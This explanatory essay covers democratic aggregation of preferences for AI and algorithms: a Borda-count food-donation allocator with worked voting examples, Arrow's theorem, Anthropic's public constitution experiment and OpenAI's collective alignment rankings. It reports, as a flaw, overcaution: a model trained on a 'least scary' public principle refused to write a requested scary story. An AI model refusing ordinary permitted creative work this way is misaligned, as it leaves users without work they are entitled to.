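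The two methods sometimes brought out different priorities in the same person. One employee's comparisons favoured short drives, because the comparisons reminded her of real working days, while her written rule put poverty and income first. She chose the model trained on her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. A shelter director chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the trained model predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles. The researchers asked participants to choose between the two, so they didn't have to decide for them whether their choices or their principles reflected their "real" priorities.

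### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the available recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. In general, with *m* recipients, the one in place *k* earns *m* − *k* points from each model.

Suppose three recipients could take a load of bread. The shelter is close by, the pantry is further away, and the after-school club is furthest away, in the poorest district. Each group below has the same number of votes as in the project, but the rankings are invented, and everyone within a group ranks the recipients the same way.

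| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Club | Shelter | Pantry |

- Shelter: 46 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 103
- Pantry: 46 × 1 + 24 × 1 + 19 × 2 = 108
- Club: 24 × 2 + 19 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 89

The pantry wins, although only the volunteers put it first. If only first choices counted, the shelter would win with 46 votes. If each group had 25 votes, a Borda count would give the bread to the club, with 125 points to the pantry's 100. Any of the three recipients can win with the same rankings, depending on how the votes are counted and how many each group has.

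Now suppose the club turns out to be closed. Although it came last, removing it changes the result. Staff and donors both prefer the shelter to the pantry, so the shelter now wins by 57 points to 43. Holding a separate vote on each pair doesn't help either. The shelter beats the pantry by 57 to 43, the pantry beats the club by 65 to 35, and the club beats the shelter by 54 to 46, so each option loses to one of the others.

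The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Three requirements would be reasonable: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too; the group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way. No rule can meet all three. A Borda count fails the second because the group's order of A and B can depend on C, as it did when the club closed.

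The theorem guarantees problems for some possible sets of rankings, but they are much less common when people broadly agree, so voting can still be useful and some rules can be better than others. The participants in Pittsburgh agreed on a good deal. All of them favoured poorer areas over richer ones, and every group had distance among its three most important factors. But somebody still has to decide which flaw to accept. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and copes well when rankings are only rough estimates of what people want. Participants liked it, and four mentioned that it was democratic. Three also had difficulty thinking of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that it was the best rule.

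### Forty-six votes for three people

The participants set the groups' weights themselves. All but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged their suggestions to get 46 per cent for staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave staff the most weight, because staff run the operation and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave the least weight to donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

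The members of each group then shared its votes equally. There were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, so each employee had about 15 votes and each person from a recipient organisation had three.

Even when people vote on the weights, someone has to decide how to count the votes. The researchers used a plain average of 15 people's votes, and only two of those people were donors. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a similar process for public budgets. Residents vote online on how much of the money should follow individual votes and how much weight each field of impact should get, but the organisers design that first vote. Still, a low weight for donors is easier to defend if the donors themselves support it than if an engineer picked it.

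The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Both are real obstacles, but clients can judge whether a third delivery of bread is useful without knowing how it reached them.

The participants had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered questions about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers planned to recruit more minority participants and to include clients later.

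### What the program would have done

The researchers tested the finished program on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had assigned over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Donations per recipient organisation (median) | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Poverty rate in the area served (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
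| Distance driven (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program would have spread food more evenly than the dispatchers did and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter drives. The dispatchers' usual choices evidently could have been both fairer and more efficient, so the trade-off between the two goals was milder than everyone had feared.

However, this is only weak evidence for the value of the vote itself. A formula written by one employee in an afternoon might also have done better than overworked dispatchers relying on memory, but the researchers didn't test one. Their simulation accounted for opening hours and the type of food, but not for recipients who turn down deliveries or trips that no volunteer signs up to drive.

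Participants also learned from one another's models. One employee had assumed that volunteers wanted short drives, but found that many gave distance less weight than expected. "You end up hearing from the people who care", the employee said. Companies that learn from clicks and complaints also end up hearing from the people who care. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

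The researchers built the program into the software that 412 Food Rescue already used. It shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. In 2019, the next step was to use it on live donations. *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture by one of the program's designers (Procaccia, 2026), still takes all of its results from the 2019 paper, so the evidence for the program comes from a simulation.

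*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. The participants in Pittsburgh had more say than most, since the factors came from interviews and they could write their own rules. But the organisation had already decided to use a program when they were deciding how it should share out donations.

### A constitution written by the public

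Chatbot makers also combine people's preferences, usually without calling it a vote. When the people who compare answers disagree, training settles on some compromise between them without anyone openly choosing a voting rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that this compromise is only implicit. The same happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls what the model learns an "aggregate determination" of what it should prefer.

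In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried a more open method with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list, and the two organisations wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one.

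Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults took part, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced unusable data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. There were 275 statements left after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant.

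A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a small one on everything. The researchers instead sorted participants into groups by how similarly they had voted, which produced two, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with a statement. Take two invented statements, each with 86 per cent support overall, where one group is exactly twice as large as the other:

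| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 86% agree | 86% agree | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| Statement B | 95% agree | 68% agree | 0.95 × 0.68 = 0.65 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so A would get in and B would not. It fell there only because the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.

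People agreed more than one might expect, with one side leading the other by about 75 percentage points on a typical statement. About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, but the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also answered some questions more readily. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, it answered yes, while the other model declined to give advice. Anthropic kept its own constitution but later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability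 rights, when it trained its Claude 3 models.

### What agreement can hide

One of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused to write one, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution complied. The voters had probably been thinking of menacing machines, and nobody had shown them how the principle would affect a request for a scary story. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour.

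In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) let people describe their preferences in their own words. Nearly everybody wanted truthfulness, but they defined it in different and conflicting ways. People disagreed openly on other questions, such as how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. High agreement on a statement may therefore partly reflect how vague it is.

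The scoring method also leaves out disputes. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the constitution contains neither. A chatbot still has to respond when someone asks whether vaccination should be compulsory, and its answer will then depend on the rest of its training, which Anthropic controls. The researchers didn't ask the public how to settle conflicts between the principles in the constitution, or which principles mattered most.

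*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little harsh, because the larger of the two groups could not impose a principle that the smaller one strongly opposed. But this protects only minorities that show up as a group in the voting. Blind users, for example, might be a few per cent of each group and have no effect on either score. Dividing people into more groups would protect more minorities but make agreement harder to reach. If 90 per cent of each group agree, a statement scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* adds that the process has no formal guarantees and does not use established results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules. Using those results would reveal a method's flaws in advance, though Arrow's theorem means that some would remain.

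### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by asking people about particular answers. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their ranking.

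OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the rules capture people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of its agreement with people may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the rules. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other. If that was much less than 80 per cent, the figure mostly shows that the rules suit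 the average person.

Researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI explains that participants judged single answers and so could not weigh wider dangers. Someone might reasonably like a persuasive political message without considering the effect of a campaign ordering a million of them, each written for a particular voter. They might also approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

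Those are good reasons not to follow the rankings automatically. But OpenAI didn't explain the dangers to the participants and ask again, or show them the final proposals to check that it had understood them. It also says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher that change would sit in its hierarchy of rules, so the public has the least influence on the rules that override all the others.

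OpenAI has continued this work with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released a set of contested requests together with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Others can therefore see why a crowd preferred an answer, as well as which one it preferred. This should make it harder to hide disagreement inside an average, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

### The sponsor's last word

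Anthropic has since asked far more people for their views than it did in 2023, but about broader matters. In June 2026 it published a survey, conducted by the polling company YouGov, that asked 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and how they wanted it governed (Anthropic, 2026). In July it asked the public to send in questions and promised to report what it does about them (Anthropic, *Inviting hard questions*, 2026). No rule connects the responses to either exercise with how Claude behaves.

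InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the constitution listed separate rules, while the new one explains the reasons behind each principle. Experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. A reasoned text may well guide a model better than a list of 75 short statements, but it is harder to put together from votes, because people can agree or disagree with a sentence more easily than with a long argument.

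*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, sums up the document's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides". It argues that the more thorough such a text is, the more it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating.

The companies can reasonably reply that they are responsible for what their products do, that a thousand people can make a bad decision, and that a sponsor who had to accept any result might never ask the public. 412 Food Rescue also kept the final decision, and nearly all of its participants were glad that a human dispatcher would make it. But its dispatchers can see how each group ranked a recipient, so they know when they are overruling someone. A chatbot company could similarly publish every proposal with its level of support and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. It could also promise beforehand to adopt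 any change that passes a certain threshold of support unless it can show a specific danger.

That would still leave the company to judge its own reasons, and few people seem willing to trust it with that. In Anthropic's survey, 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government got 20 per cent and independent experts 43 per cent. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could hear about the dangers that OpenAI's participants had no chance to consider, and no sponsor would edit its conclusions. But somebody would have to choose its members and pay for it, and unless governments gave its decisions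 legal force, the companies could treat them as advisory.
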